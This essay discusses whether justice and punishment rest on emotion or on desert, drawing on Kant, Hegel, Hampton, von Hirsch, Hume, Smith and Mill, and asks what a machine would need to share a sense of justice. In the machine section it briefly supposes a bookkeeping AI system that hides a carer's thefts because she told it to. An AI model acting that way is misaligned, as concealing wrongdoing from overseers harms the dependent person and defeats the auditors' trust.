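# Justice, Punishment and Emotion, and Whether a Machine Could Have a Sense of Justice

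## What is a sense of justice, and in what ways could it be emotional?

A sense of justice is the capacity to judge what is just, to be motivated by that judgement, and to react to injustice. People tend to notice their sense of justice when something goes wrong. For example, when a thief keeps the money, an onlooker may feel angry and think that the thief deserves to suffer for it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the anger and the thought are related. The thought may be a perception of something true about the thief, which the anger merely accompanies. It may be the anger itself, expressed in words. Or the anger may produce the judgement and the onlooker may find reasons for it only afterwards, which psychologists call rationalisation.

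Some philosophers have wanted to include both feeling and reason in the sense of justice. In *The Sense of Justice*, the political philosopher Rawls (1963) set out to show how Rousseau might have been right to call it a "true sentiment of the heart enlightened by reason". If a sense of justice is partly a feeling, a machine that feels nothing might lack one, however well it decides cases.

### Sharing and punishing

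Distributive justice concerns who should have how much of the money, care or work. Retributive justice concerns what should happen to people who have done wrong. In ordinary life the two overlap. The primatologist Frans de Waal tells of a handyman in a French seaside town who spent a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The labour was worth more than 600 euros, and the neighbour and his wife ate lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggested that they take a diving course together. The handyman saw a chance for the neighbour to repay him with a gift worth about 150 euros. He said he would love to come but did not have the money, and the neighbour went alone.

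The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses the story because readers are likely to have a bad feeling towards the neighbour and to think he acted wrongly. This is how people react to wrongdoers, even though the complaint is about sharing and hardly anyone would want a court to punish him.

Not every unpleasant thing a state does to someone is punishment, so the term needs a definition. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* defines legal punishment as the intentional infliction of harm by a legitimate authority on someone it believes has broken the law, because it believes this. A government that secretly locks a man up because he knows about an illegal programme is not punishing him, even if he has also robbed a shop. Some theorists dislike the word "harm", since a punishment might do the offender good on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's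 *Legal Punishment* (2001) requires only that the punisher intend a burden, and adds that punishment also condemns. A conviction for theft censures the offender as well as burdening her, whereas a parking ticket costs the driver money without anyone having to think worse of her.

The loss or suffering that a punishment imposes is usually called hard treatment, as distinct from the condemnation it expresses. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment requires both, and he defined it partly in terms of emotion, as a conventional way of expressing "resentment and indignation" together with disapproval of what the offender did. Primoratz (1989), in *Punishment as Language*, points out that this defines the practice without justifying it. For example, a hanging may express public fury and still be wrong.

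Resentment is anger at a wrong done to oneself, and indignation is anger at a wrong done to someone else. Both involve more than distress at harm. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson compares a man who treads on another's hand by accident, while trying to help, with a man who does it out of contempt. The pain may be just as sharp, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to people's good or ill will "reactive attitudes". The Open University's notes on the text describe indignation as the "vicarious" counterpart of resentment in his account, felt on behalf of others. *The Retributive Sentiments* puts moralised anger in the same group.

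Desert is what a person is due, good or bad, because of what he or she has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) analyses it as a relation between a person, the thing she deserves, and the fact about her that makes her deserve it. Feinberg thought that desert comes before institutions, so a thief deserves something even if no legislature has set a sentence. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their wrong, whether or not the punishment does any good. Its main rival, consequentialism, justifies punishment by its benefits, chiefly the prevention of crime. According to *The Retributive Sentiments* (2020), many philosophers who write about moral responsibility are retributivists because angry emotions are central to their account of morality.

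### The case of the carer

A carer stole 20,000 pounds from an old man. The theft is discovered ten years later. By then the old man is dead, the carer has reformed and is ill, and punishing her would deter nobody. Is there still any reason to punish her?

Punishing the carer would not bring the usual benefits. Nobody needs to lock her up to stop her stealing again, and there is nothing left to reform. A consequentialist might still count the satisfaction of people who want to see her suffer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the possible goods of punishment, so suppose that nobody wants that either. She may well owe the old man's estate 20,000 pounds, but repaying a debt is not a punishment, since an honest borrower has to do it too. The question about the carer would remain even if she had repaid all the money.

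The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harsher case of the same sort. Illness has left a convicted rapist unable to offend again. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island and have him report to a prison occasionally for staged videos, so that everyone else thinks he is being punished harshly and is still deterred. Many people think there is still some reason to treat him worse than that. But their reaction may come partly from theSThought of him on a beach and partly from horror at the crime. The carer gets no holiday, her crime was taking money, and she is ill, so people's indignation is tempered by pity. Anyone who still thinks she deserves punishment is relying almost entirely on either desert or a feeling, and it is hard to tell which by introspection.

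The question is whether there is *a* reason, and other reasons may outweigh it. A retributivist can hold that the carer deserves a year in prison and also that the court should show her mercy because she is sick.

### What an emotion includes

Suppose that an auditor goes through the old bank statements and sees what the carer did. She takes the withdrawals as a betrayal, which is an appraisal of the situation. Her heart beats faster and her jaw tightens. The state feels unpleasant, and she is ready to act: she wants to confront the carer, or report her. Appraisal, bodily change, feeling and readiness to act are the parts that most accounts of emotion include, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), which uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear, adds facial expression and a shift of attention. (Affect is a wider term, covering moods as well as emotions,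 and how pleasant or intense they are.)

Theorists largely agree on this list but disagree about which item makes the state an emotion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the main answers by whether they pick the feeling, the motivation or the evaluation. Aristotle combined several of these when he defined anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, because of a real or imagined slight to oneself or someone close.

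The strength of the claim that justice is emotional depends on what an emotion is. The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have held that an emotion is an evaluative judgement. If they are right, judging that the carer wronged the old man comes very close to being angry with her already, and calling justice emotional means little more than that it involves such judgements. William James took an emotion to be the feeling of one's own bodily changes. On his view the claim is much stronger, and it seems false of a magistrate working calmly through her fortieth file of the day.

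Emotions can also be right or wrong about their objects. Fear suits something dangerous, and anger suits a slight or an offence. If it turns out that the old man gave the carer the money, the auditor no longer has a reason to be angry, and the anger ought to fade. A headache can't be mistaken in this way, and this difference is one reason some philosophers think we might learn something about right and wrong from emotions.

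### Four claims about justice and emotion

The sentence "justice is an emotional response" can mean at least four things:

- emotions cause our judgements about what is just (the causal claim);
- those judgements consist in emotions, or are about emotions (the constitutive claim);
- emotions are evidence for or against the judgements (the evidential claim);
- emotions ought to guide punishment (the practical claim).

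Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgements consist in, depend on, or are about emotional responses. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, distinguishes four theses, about what explains moral judgements, what they consist in, how people come to know that they are true, and what sort of fact would make them true. He notes that one can accept some of these and reject the rest. The practical claim, which is about what to do with the emotions, is not on his list, and many people hold it without having any theory of moral judgement.

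The causal claim can be true while the constitutive claim is false. A judge who is still angry after quarrelling with her husband at breakfast may judge the carer more harshly than she otherwise would. Her anger helped cause the judgement, but the judgement itself may be an ordinary belief about what the carer deserves. Rationalists have never denied that this happens. Kauppinen remarks that they have traditionally regarded emotion as a distorting influence.

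Conversely, a judgement can be about an emotion without being caused by one. Suppose that to judge the theft unjust is to believe that it merits indignation, which is roughly what some sentimentalists think. A magistrate can form that belief from the case file while feeling nothing. And if the judgement is itself the emotion, the emotion still does not cause it, because nothing causes itself.

Whether an emotion is good evidence is a further question. The judge's anger left over from breakfast is not evidence about the carer, and once she notices that it made her more severe, she has a reason to distrust her severity. Debunking arguments generalise from cases like hers, concluding that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. But an emotion can also be good evidence without causing or constituting any verdict. A visitor might feel uneasy at the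 way the carer talks about the old man's savings, suspend judgement, and make up his mind from accounts that he would have checked anyway. His unease would still be good evidence of the theft.

On the practical claim, Kant, a stern retributivist, forbade anyone to punish out of hatred. Someone could agree with him and still believe that hatred drives most punishment. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian jurist, took the opposite view. He thought hatred of criminals was natural and healthy, and wanted the criminal law to give it regular satisfaction. But on Primoratz's reading, Stephen had no doubt that the public already knew right from wrong and that its hatred rested on this knowledge, so he could accept the practical claim without the constitutive one. Hanna argues in *The Passions of Punishment* that resentment and indignation do not commit anyone to punishing. If he is right, a person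 could believe that moral judgements are made of indignation and still want to abolish punishment. Similarly, most people feel indignation at the neighbour with the skylight but no wish for hard treatment.

Even if people punish because they are angry, it does not follow that desert is an illusion. That conclusion also requires the premise that anger does not track what people deserve, which needs its own argument.

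### What a machine could share

To say that a machine shares our sense of justice is ambiguous in much the same way.

A program could reach the same verdicts as experienced magistrates in a thousand theft cases, including the carer's. But it might do so by considering little besides the sum of money that changed hands. It would then still convict the carer if it were told that the old man gave her the 20,000 pounds as a present.

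Or it could reach those verdicts for the right reasons. Its answer would then change with the facts relevant to the wrong, such as what the carer knew, what she intended and how much the old man trusted her, but not with her accent or postcode.

A machine may give verdicts and reasons about justice without acting on them. A system that keeps the old man's books might explain impeccably why theft from a dependent person is wrong, and then hide the withdrawals because the carer told it to. To share a sense of justice more fully, the system would have to be moved by its judgement to refuse or raise the alarm. The Earl of Shaftesbury, who introduced the idea of a moral sense around 1700, set a demanding standard for virtue. He thought that even the kindest dog cannot be virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its own affections and act from what it then feels. A machine might meet part of this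 standard through a functional emotion, an internal state that influences behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not the machine feels anything.

Finally, the machine could feel the injustice, or answer for its verdicts. An emotion is felt if there is something it is like to have it. Answering for a verdict means explaining it and taking the blame if it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks two questions about anyone who might deserve punishment: whether they can be responsible for wrongdoing, and whether they can understand the punishment as condemnation and not just as rough treatment. Small children and animals plainly have feelings, but they may be incapable of either. Some philosophers think that a company can deserve punishment. If they are right, something can be responsible for wrongdoing without having feelings, since a company presumably has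 none.

A person can have some of these without the others. A fanatic, for example, can feel intense indignation and make great sacrifices to act on it while getting every verdict wrong.

What a machine would need to have a sense of justice depends on which of the claims about emotion is true. If the constitutive claim holds in its strongest form, judging the carer's theft unjust consists in feeling an emotion. A machine without feelings could then give the right punishment for her every time without ever having judged anything unjust. If emotions only cause such judgements in human beings, a machine might reach the same judgement without them.

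## Can punishment be justified by desert without appeal to feeling?

When a retributivist says the carer deserves a year in prison, someone may reply that he is just angry with her. To answer, the retributivist needs an argument that a person who felt no anger could accept. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought retribution allowed for such an argument. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, whereas retribution "need involve no emotional tone", or involves only pleasure that justice has been done.

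The argument has to show that the carer's crime is itself a reason to punish her. This is much harder than showing that courts may not punish the innocent. Many people accept that restriction but think the only reason to punish the guilty is the good it does, a position philosophers call negative retributivism. A negative retributivist would let the carer go, because punishing her would do no good.

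### Kant and the last murderer

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant begins from the principle that nobody may treat a human being merely as a means to other people's purposes. A judge who jails a man only to frighten others treats him this way. So a court must first find him guilty of a crime, and only then may it consider what good his punishment might do. Duindam imagines a state that punishes an innocent woman, Cecile, because the public believes she did something horrendous. Punishing her deters imitators and calms the public. Some utilitarian theories would allow this, and Kant's principle explains why it is wrong without appeal to anyone's feelings about her.

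So far this only protects the innocent. Kant also thinks that courts must punish the guilty, and by the right amount. He bases this on a principle of equality. Whatever undeserved evil you do to someone else, he says, you do to yourself. A thief makes all property insecure, including his own, so he can't complain when the court takes his away. Kant thinks a murderer must be executed, but he does not always want the punishment to copy the crime. He would make a rich man who insults a poorer one apologise in public and kiss the other man's hand, since a fine would not hurt him.

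Kant does not allow a punishment to be reduced for the sake of some benefit. If a medical college offered to spare a condemned man's life on the condition that he submit to dangerous experiments and survive them, the court should refuse with contempt, however much the doctors would learn. Kant also holds that if a people living on an island agreed to disband and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Otherwise they would bear "blood guilt" as collaborators in his crime.

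The island case raises the same problem as the carer's, but with higher stakes, because no society will remain for the execution to protect. The principle about means doesn't require the execution, since if the islanders sailed away and left the murderer alone with some food, they would not be using him or anyone else for their own ends. The argument for execution therefore depends on the principle of equality, and it is hard to see why equality justifies a second death. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that retribution looks like "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" in which two evils, wickedness and suffering, combine to make a good.

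Retributivists reply that suffering is not always bad. Grief hurts, but we would think less of a widow who felt none, and suffering may likewise be fitting for a wrongdoer. The analogy is not very close, because the widow's grief is her own response to her loss, whereas other people inflict the murderer's suffering on him. Remorse is a better match for grief, and the carer may already feel a great deal of it.

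Other retributivists say that the good punishment achieves is simply justice. Rosebury objects in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* that people agree so little about what "justice" means that each side reads its own theory of punishment into the word, and the dispute starts again.

Kant's talk of blood guilt suggests an older source for his certainty. Bennett (2013), in *Retributivist Theories*, connects blood guilt with ideas of moral pollution like those in the story of Thebes, which suffered for failing to act against its king, Oedipus. Readers who do not believe in pollution may still feel that the murderer must not get away with it, but then they are relying on that feeling.

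Scholars also dispute whether Kant was as thorough a retributivist as the island suggests. Byrd (1989), in *Kant's Theory of Punishment*, proposed an influential mixed reading, in which the state threatens punishment to deter crime and retribution governs how it carries out the threat. Pickering (2020), in *Against the Hybrid Interpretation of Kant’s Theory of Punishment*, replies that there is weak textual evidence for the deterrent half and none for the retributive half. *A Kantian critique of Kant's theory of punishment* (2000) finds both elements in the text but argues that the resulting theory contradicts Kant's own concept of law. It recommends rehabilitation and deterring the offender from reoffending instead. Yost surveys critics who doubt that Kant's principles require the death penalty.

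If Byrd is right, Kant does not think desert alone justifies having prisons. Kant's island example is hard to reconcile with her reading, since nobody is left to deter, though she could reply that a state must carry out the threats it has made. The argument about means is good whatever Kant intended, but it supports only the ban on punishing the innocent.

### Hegel and the honour of being punished

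Hegel argued in 1821 that punishment instead serves to restore the right that a crime violates. A thief acts as if the owner had no right to the money, which is an attack on rights as such. If she goes unpunished, her act stands as though it were valid, and punishment annuls it. Hegel adds that the thief is a rational being, whose acts imply rules. By stealing, the carer laid down the rule that one person may override another's rights, and the court honours her as rational by applying that rule to her. In his view, a state that merely tried to frighten her would be treating her like a dog threatened with a stick.

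Du Bois-Pedain, in *Hegel and the justification of real-world penal sanctions*, defends a version of this. She argues that punishment in the real world recognises the offender as a bearer of rights who takes part with everyone else in a system of mutual recognition. Hegel and some later retributivists even speak of a right to be punished. They mean a right to be treated as someone who can answer for what she does, rather than as a patient or a dangerous animal, and a president who pardons an offender clearly does not violate that right.

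It is not clear what punishment annuls. The old man died without getting his money back, and imprisoning his carer for a year won't change that. Perhaps punishment annuls the theft's implicit claim that he had no right to the money. But a court can reject that claim by convicting the carer and ordering her to repay his estate.

A Hegelian could answer that a right is hardly a right if nobody will enforce it, so a state that convicted thieves and sent them all home would not really be upholding property. That is true of a state that did this habitually, but the point is about keeping rights secure in future, and releasing one sick woman ten years later does not make anyone's property less secure. The argument about honour does not justify prison either, because a court already treats the carer as rational when it hears her defence, tells her that she did wrong and expects an apology.

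### Morris and the unfair advantage

The American philosopher Herbert Morris tried to derive the offender's debt from ordinary fairness. He published the argument in 1968, and Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton’s Theory of Punishment*, defends it against its critics. It goes roughly like this:

1. Rules against violence and deception benefit everyone.
2. They do so only because most people restrain themselves when they would like to break them.
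3. Someone who breaks the rules keeps the benefits but throws off the burden of restraint, and so gains an unfair advantage over those who carried it.
4. Justice requires the state to take unfair advantages away.
5. Punishment takes this one away.

None of these premises refers to anger or includes the claim that the wicked should suffer. The argument also explains why repayment might not be enough. Even if the carer returns the 20,000 pounds, she has still taken a liberty that honest carers denied themselves.

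It also helps with the question of who is entitled to punish, which desert alone leaves open. The legal philosopher David Dolinko imagines a father who leaves almost everything to his reprobate son and a pittance to the loving one. The loving son may deserve half, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from his brother and give it to him. Likewise, the carer might deserve prison without anyone having the right to put her there. If she owes a debt to everybody who obeys the law, the state can collect it for them.

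But the wrong of rape does not seem to be an unfair advantage over the law-abiding. Most men have no wish to rape anyone, so the rapist has not taken anything that they gave up. Jean Hampton, another American philosopher, called this picture of crime "repulsive", because people who value right relationships with others do not regard the law against rape as a burden they would gladly shed. The argument also seems to misidentify who has a complaint against the rapist. He wronged the woman he raped, and it would be strange to tell her that his debt is to everyone who obeyed the law.

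A defender of fair play might say that the burden is obeying the law as a whole, and that nearly everyone finds some part of that irksome, such as paying taxes. But then the rapist and the tax evader have shirked the same burden, and it is unclear why the rapist deserves the longer sentence.

Measuring the advantage crime by crime also gives odd results. A successful fraud may well put the offender further ahead than a murder committed in a moment of temper. The philosopher Michael Davis suggested imagining an auction of licences to commit crimes and basing the severity of each punishment on the price of the licence. But that price would depend on what the bidders wanted and could afford, which has little to do with, for example, what rape does to a woman. In *Proportionality in the Philosophy of Punishment*, the penal theorist von Hirsch (1991) asks why an offender should count as more free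 when he takes someone's life than when he takes property. Von Hirsch had once accepted the fair-play theory, as had Jeffrie Murphy, who later criticised it. Morris also moved away from it.

Dagger thinks they gave up too soon. In Morris's account, the criminal takes his advantage with no regard for other people's rights, rather than receiving it like a windfall. Morris measured the advantage partly by the seriousness of the interest the criminal invaded and by the criminal's state of mind. Someone who exploits other people's restraint treats himself as more important than they are. This contempt may be slight, as in littering, or extreme, as in rape.

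I doubt that anyone would have called the theory repulsive if Morris had put it like this.

But on this version, rape is so grave because of the rapist's contempt for the woman, and his advantage over the law-abiding hardly matters. That is close to Hampton's own theory. Dagger accepts this and thinks the two positions are substantially the same.

### Hampton and the false claim

Hampton first believed that punishment should morally educate the offender. She gave this up partly because the lesson would be lost on zealots and sociopaths, and partly because the theory left out the victims. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which she wrote with Murphy, she starts from the premise that people have equal worth. A wrongdoer who uses his victim for his own purposes acts as though he were worth more than she is. The implied claim is false, and someone has to correct it. Punishment does so by letting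 the victim defeat him, usually through the state, and the defeat symbolises their true relative value.

Hampton's theory handles rape much better than the fair play theory does, because rape plainly degrades the victim. Tax evasion is harder for her theory to explain, but Hampton says the evader also represents himself as superior to the people who pay.

One objection is that Hampton confuses a wrong with the message it sends. Rape is wrong because of the act itself, not because of what it implies about anyone's status. Hampton could perhaps accept this and reply that the message is only the part of the wrong that punishment can still address.

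It is harder to explain why correcting the message requires hard treatment. The state could publicly affirm the victim's equality, condemn the rapist and make him pay compensation. A natural reply is that if a government responded to rape with only a solemn announcement, women would reasonably doubt that it meant it. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the state must do something burdensome enough to be believed. It does not show that the burden should increase with the gravity of the crime, or that the rapist should bear it. The state might prove its sincerity by giving the victim a house and a generous pension. Most people would feel that she was still owed something if the rapist went about his life as before. Hampton would say that they are recognising her equal worth, but they may just want him to suffer.

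### How much does anyone deserve?

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, a court still needs to know how much to punish. Taking ten dollars from a man who stole ten dollars is too lenient, and torturing a torturer is barbaric, so most retributivists have given up repaying like with like. They argue instead that punishment should be proportional to the crime.

Von Hirsch, in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, bases proportionality on blame. Since punishment condemns, a court that punishes one crime more severely than another condemns that crime more, so the sentences ought to follow the order of blameworthiness. Suppose that a legislature ranks three crimes and considers two scales of imprisonment:

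| Crime | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from an employer | 1 year | 2 years |
| Burglary of a home | 2 years | 4 years |
| Armed robbery | 5 years | 10 years |

Both scales follow the ranking. They also give the same relative severity, with the burglar serving twice as long as the thief and the robber five times as long. This is ordinal proportionality, which concerns how sentences compare with one another. Von Hirsch's *Commensurability and Crime Prevention* (1983) requires both the order of penalties and the spacing between them to reflect the gravity of the crimes. It separately requires parity, meaning that equally blameworthy offenders receive equally severe sentences.

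Scale B is scale A multiplied by two. Multiplying by any other positive number would also preserve the order and the ratios, so a scale of one, two and five weeks would pass too. Even if we knew exactly how much worse robbery is than burglary, we could not work out from this whether a burglar deserves two years or four.

Cardinal proportionality concerns the absolute amount of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* shows why such a standard seems necessary. A legislature could rank every crime correctly on a scale of fines from 1 to 100 dollars or prison terms from 40 to 60 years. Murderers would pay 100 dollars under the first scale, and litterers would spend 40 years in prison under the second.

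Von Hirsch accepts that there is no exact answer. Armed robbers deserve substantial punishment, he says, but nobody can tell by reflection whether this means two years or three. Convention partly determines how much blame a year in prison conveys, so a society has to anchor its scale of punishments somewhere. After that, judges have much less freedom. They may not give one robber three years and another eight because the second seems more likely to reoffend, since this would treat him as more to blame for the same act.

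Von Hirsch does think there are reasons to keep the whole scale low. The harsher the penalties, the more the law relies on threats and the less it appeals to people's sense of right and wrong. That favours scale A, but not because burglars deserve exactly two years.

He also considers whether a scale can be too mild. In his 1991 article he imagines a society whose members steal a great deal but are almost never violent, and which punishes theft with fines. It could respect the ranking by fining violent offenders somewhat more. But he suggests that it arguably ought to imprison them, at least briefly, because a fine would not convey enough disapproval. Many readers will agree, but that conclusion does not follow from the ranking alone.

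Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban found that people from many backgrounds rank ordinary wrongs in much the same order, even when two thefts differ mainly in whether the thief walked into an open garage or broke into a locked house. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch’s Censure Theory*, warns against treating this agreement as agreement about desert. People may have learned the order from the courts, and someone who cares only about deterrence can also want a longer sentence for murder than for robbery.

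Berman (2020) points out that philosophers who endorse proportionality disagree about whether a sentence can be disproportionately lenient. If proportionality only sets a maximum, letting the carer off entirely does not violate it.

### Why suffering?

A woman might accept everything in these arguments except the idea that wrongdoers should suffer. She agrees with Kant that the islanders may not use anyone merely as a means, but asks why they can't leave the murderer behind. She agrees with Hegel that the carer is a rational being who must answer for the theft, so she would hold a trial and stop at the verdict. She grants Morris that the carer owes something to people who restrained themselves, and proposes that the carer meet this obligation by reading to hospice patients. She would be glad if the carer loved the work. She would honour Hampton's victim with the house and the pension.

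A retributivist will think that she has missed something each time, but that something seems to be the claim that the guilty ought to suffer, which the arguments were supposed to prove. Von Hirsch largely takes her side. He thinks that wrongdoers deserve blame, but that if punishment did nothing to prevent crime, the state should express that blame without inflicting hardship.

This does not refute retributivism, because every moral argument has to start somewhere. Utilitarians don't prove that pain is bad either. Michael Moore, a leading retributivist, argues that desert can be justified either by deriving it from a more general principle of justice or by showing that it best fits our judgements about particular cases. If the derivations fall short, a retributivist can still appeal to cases like the carer's, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is clear that the vast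 majority of people share the retributive intuition.

Sentimentalists object here that a strong reaction that is hard to derive from anything else is what we would expect if it came from anger. Bennett describes how this could work. A person who is ashamed wants to cover her face, and doing so feels right. Similarly, to someone who is indignant, the crime itself may seem to call for harsh treatment. Moore thinks we can trust some of these emotions. But Murphy, after years of defending retributivism, came to suspect that it would have charmed him less if he had been a kinder and less angry man.

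## How could justice arise from resentment and sympathy?

If the belief that the carer deserves punishment comes from anger, we need to explain how anger could become something as orderly as justice. People get angry with referees and slow drivers, usually without believing that they deserve punishment. David Hume, Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill each tried to explain how the sense of justice arises from ordinary feelings, and recent sentimentalists still use most of their ideas.

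### Hume on property

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume denies that natural feeling could have produced justice directly. People care most about themselves, then about relations and friends, and least about strangers. Their untaught moral opinions have the same bias, so they blame a man who puts a stranger before his family. Such feelings would hardly stop a father from taking a stranger's purse when his children could use the money.

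Hume thinks the trouble is mainly about possessions. Nobody can steal your peace of mind, and a man who breaks your arm does not gain the use of it. But your money is worth as much to a thief as it was to you, and there is never enough to satisfy everyone. People gradually learn that they do better by leaving each other's goods alone, provided that others do the same. They need not promise anything, and Hume compares them to two men rowing a boat, who keep time because each can see that it suits them both. Their motive is still self-interest. People have no idea of property or injustice until they follow this convention. They do without it where they don't need it, as close friends do with their belongings and everybody does with air.

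Hume separately asks why we think honesty is a virtue and not just good policy. The auditor who discovers the carer's theft may disapprove of it despite having lost nothing. Hume explains this by sympathy, which for him means the passing of feelings from one person to another, not only pity. Theft makes life worse for the people exposed to it, and an onlooker who thinks about them catches some of their uneasiness. So self-interest leads people to set up the rules, and sympathy with the public good leads them to approve of keeping them.

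This works better for the rules as a whole than for single acts. Hume mentions a man who returns a fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot. The man acts justly, but an onlooker who sympathised with everyone affected might well wish that he had kept it. Hume also holds that when we praise an act we are really praising the natural motive behind it, and it is hard to say what natural motive honesty has. Botros (2015), in *Hume, Justice and Sympathy*, criticises several motives that scholars have suggested on his behalf, including enlightened self-interest and a motive that people merely feign. She points out that any natural motive would probably be too partial to earn impartial approval.

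Hume's theory has a larger gap when applied to the carer. It explains why her taking the 20,000 pounds was unjust, but it gives nobody a reason to want her to suffer for it. Hume mentions revenge only to say that it is less dangerous to society than greed, because it arises at intervals and is directed at particular people.

### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that resentment is the feeling that most directly prompts us to punish. He concludes that an act seems to deserve punishment when resentment seems a proper response to it, and that resentment seems proper when every impartial spectator (an onlooker with no stake in the quarrel) would share it.

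Smith separates resentment from hatred. If you hate a man, you may be pleased to hear that he has died in an accident. But if he murdered your father and then dies of a fever, you will feel cheated, because you wanted him to suffer for that murder, through your efforts, and to be sorry for it. Smith can therefore answer the woman who would convict the carer and send her home. On his account, people think a verdict alone leaves something missing because the feeling behind their judgement is a desire to make the wrongdoer suffer for what she did.

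Before sharing the victim's anger, the spectator considers the offender's motives by imagining himself in her position. If he finds that he would have felt and acted as she did, he can't share the victim's resentment, however badly the victim was hurt. A murderer on the scaffold may resent the judge who sentenced him, but nobody resents the judge on his behalf. The spectator goes on to imagine himself as the victim and grow angry only if he recoils from the offender's motives. Smith therefore calls the sense of ill desert a compound of antipathy to the offender's motives and sympathy with the victim's resentment.

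The victim need not feel any resentment. We are angry on behalf of a murdered man, who feels nothing, because we imagine what he would feel if he knew. The old man may have died without learning that his carer robbed him, but on Smith's theory it is enough that a spectator who imagines himself in the old man's place becomes angry.

### How angry should the spectator be?

Suppose the old man had a daughter who wants the carer locked up for twenty years. A spectator imagines being old and dependent and finding that the woman who washes him has been emptying his account. That makes him angry, though less angry than the daughter, since imagined injuries hurt less than real ones. Then he imagines being the carer, ill and facing twenty years in a cell. A spectator of grief has only one person to feel for, but Smith points out that resentment divides the spectator's sympathy, because whatever satisfies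 one party hurts the other. Smith thinks this is why we must tone down resentment more than almost any other passion before other people can share it.

The daughter wants people on her side and can see that they will not go along with twenty years, so she has a motive to lower her anger to a level they can share. Smith borrows a term from music and says a sufferer must "flatten" the sharpness of his passion to bring it into harmony with the people around him. If the daughter fails to do this, the spectator begins to resent her on the carer's behalf. If the spectator would be content with a year, a year is roughly what the carer deserves.

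A victim can also be too mild. Smith describes a crowd that shouts at an insulted man to stand up for himself and despises him if he never does. Yet when a victim is patient out of kindness rather than fear, spectators become angrier with the offender. This matters for the theory because it shows that spectators can be angrier than the victim, so their anger is not a weaker copy of hers.

This method has an advantage over von Hirsch's ranking of crimes because it sets an absolute amount of punishment. A spectator's anger has some actual strength, and at some point he will feel that the offender has had enough. But that point may shift. Smith admits that when a criminal is about to suffer, people who were angry with him begin to pity him and want to let him off. They then have to remind themselves that "mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent". The amount may therefore depend on whether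 the spectator is reading about the theft or watching the carer being led away. Smith sides with people's judgement in their cool hours, but he does not derive this preference from resentment.

Smith also admits that luck affects resentment. If a man can't control his frightened horse and rides someone down, we think he should never have ridden it, but if he had refused to ride it, we would have thought him timid. Smith says everybody agrees in principle that people are to blame only for what they intend, but hardly anybody's feelings conform to this. He thinks we are better off that way, because if we were as angry about wicked intentions as about wicked acts, every court would become an inquisition. That may be a good reason to be glad that our feelings depend on luck, but it does not show that the unlucky rider deserves more blame than a lucky one.

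### The sleeping sentinel

Smith argues that a humane man approves of some executions because they are useful and of others because he resents the crime. His example of the first kind is a sentinel who falls asleep on watch. Under the laws of war the sentinel must die, because carelessness like his might destroy the whole army. Smith accepts that this may be necessary and even just, but he thinks that a humane man can approve of it only with great effort. Such a man sees the sentinel as an unlucky victim, sacrificed for other people's safety, and would be glad to save him. The same man applauds when a murderer is hanged, and if the murderer escaped, he would call on God to punish him in the next world. Smith concludes from this difference in feeling that the man cannot approve of the two executions on the same ground.

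If people are reluctant because death is too harsh for falling asleep, we still need to explain why it is too harsh. They seem to measure crimes by something like the contempt or cruelty in the offender's motives, which the spectator looks at first. If they measured by danger to the public, the sentinel's crime would often count as worse than murder, because a sleeping sentinel may cause a thousand deaths and a murderer usually kills one person.

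Smith accepts that punishment is useful, but he thinks nature gave people a desire for punishment itself, as it gave them hunger, rather than leaving them to work out that society needs it. A hungry man wants his dinner without thinking about survival, and people want a murderer to hang even if they have never considered what would happen to a society without punishment.

But this explains only why people approve of punishment, and Smith says he is investigating a matter of fact, not of right. He asks on what principles "so weak and imperfect a creature as man" approves of punishing, and leaves aside how a perfect being would judge. A retributivist could accept nearly all of Smith's account and add that the spectator is angry with the murderer because the murderer deserves it.

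### Mill on self-defence

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wanted to explain the same feeling without letting it settle what is right. He tried to explain it because, he says, people tend to assume that a strong feeling reveals some fact when they cannot otherwise account for it. Retributivists who rest their case on intuitions about the guilty make a similar assumption.

Mill finds two ingredients in the sentiment of justice, a desire to punish someone who has done harm and a belief that some definite person was harmed. The desire comes from the impulse of self-defence. Every animal tries to hurt whatever hurts it or its young, but humans can sympathise with anybody, and even with other animals, so an attack on a stranger can rouse them as an attack on their own child would. They can also see that someone who threatens their society threatens them. The impulse to hit back therefore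 extends to people who have never come near them.

Mill thinks that the desire to punish has "nothing moral in it" until people subordinate it to the general good. A just person resents only those injuries that society has an interest in preventing, however badly other injuries hurt, and resents them even when they happen to someone else. A shopkeeper may be furious with a rival who takes his customers by selling better bread. If he is just, he will learn not to resent this, but he will still resent a burglary at the rival's shop.

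Mill argues that justice feels so much more binding than other useful things because it protects our security. We can do without most goods, or replace them, but we can't enjoy anything if a stronger person may take it from us the next moment. Our feelings about security are so intense that justice comes to seem different in kind from other useful things, rather than just more useful, and we regard it as an obligation.

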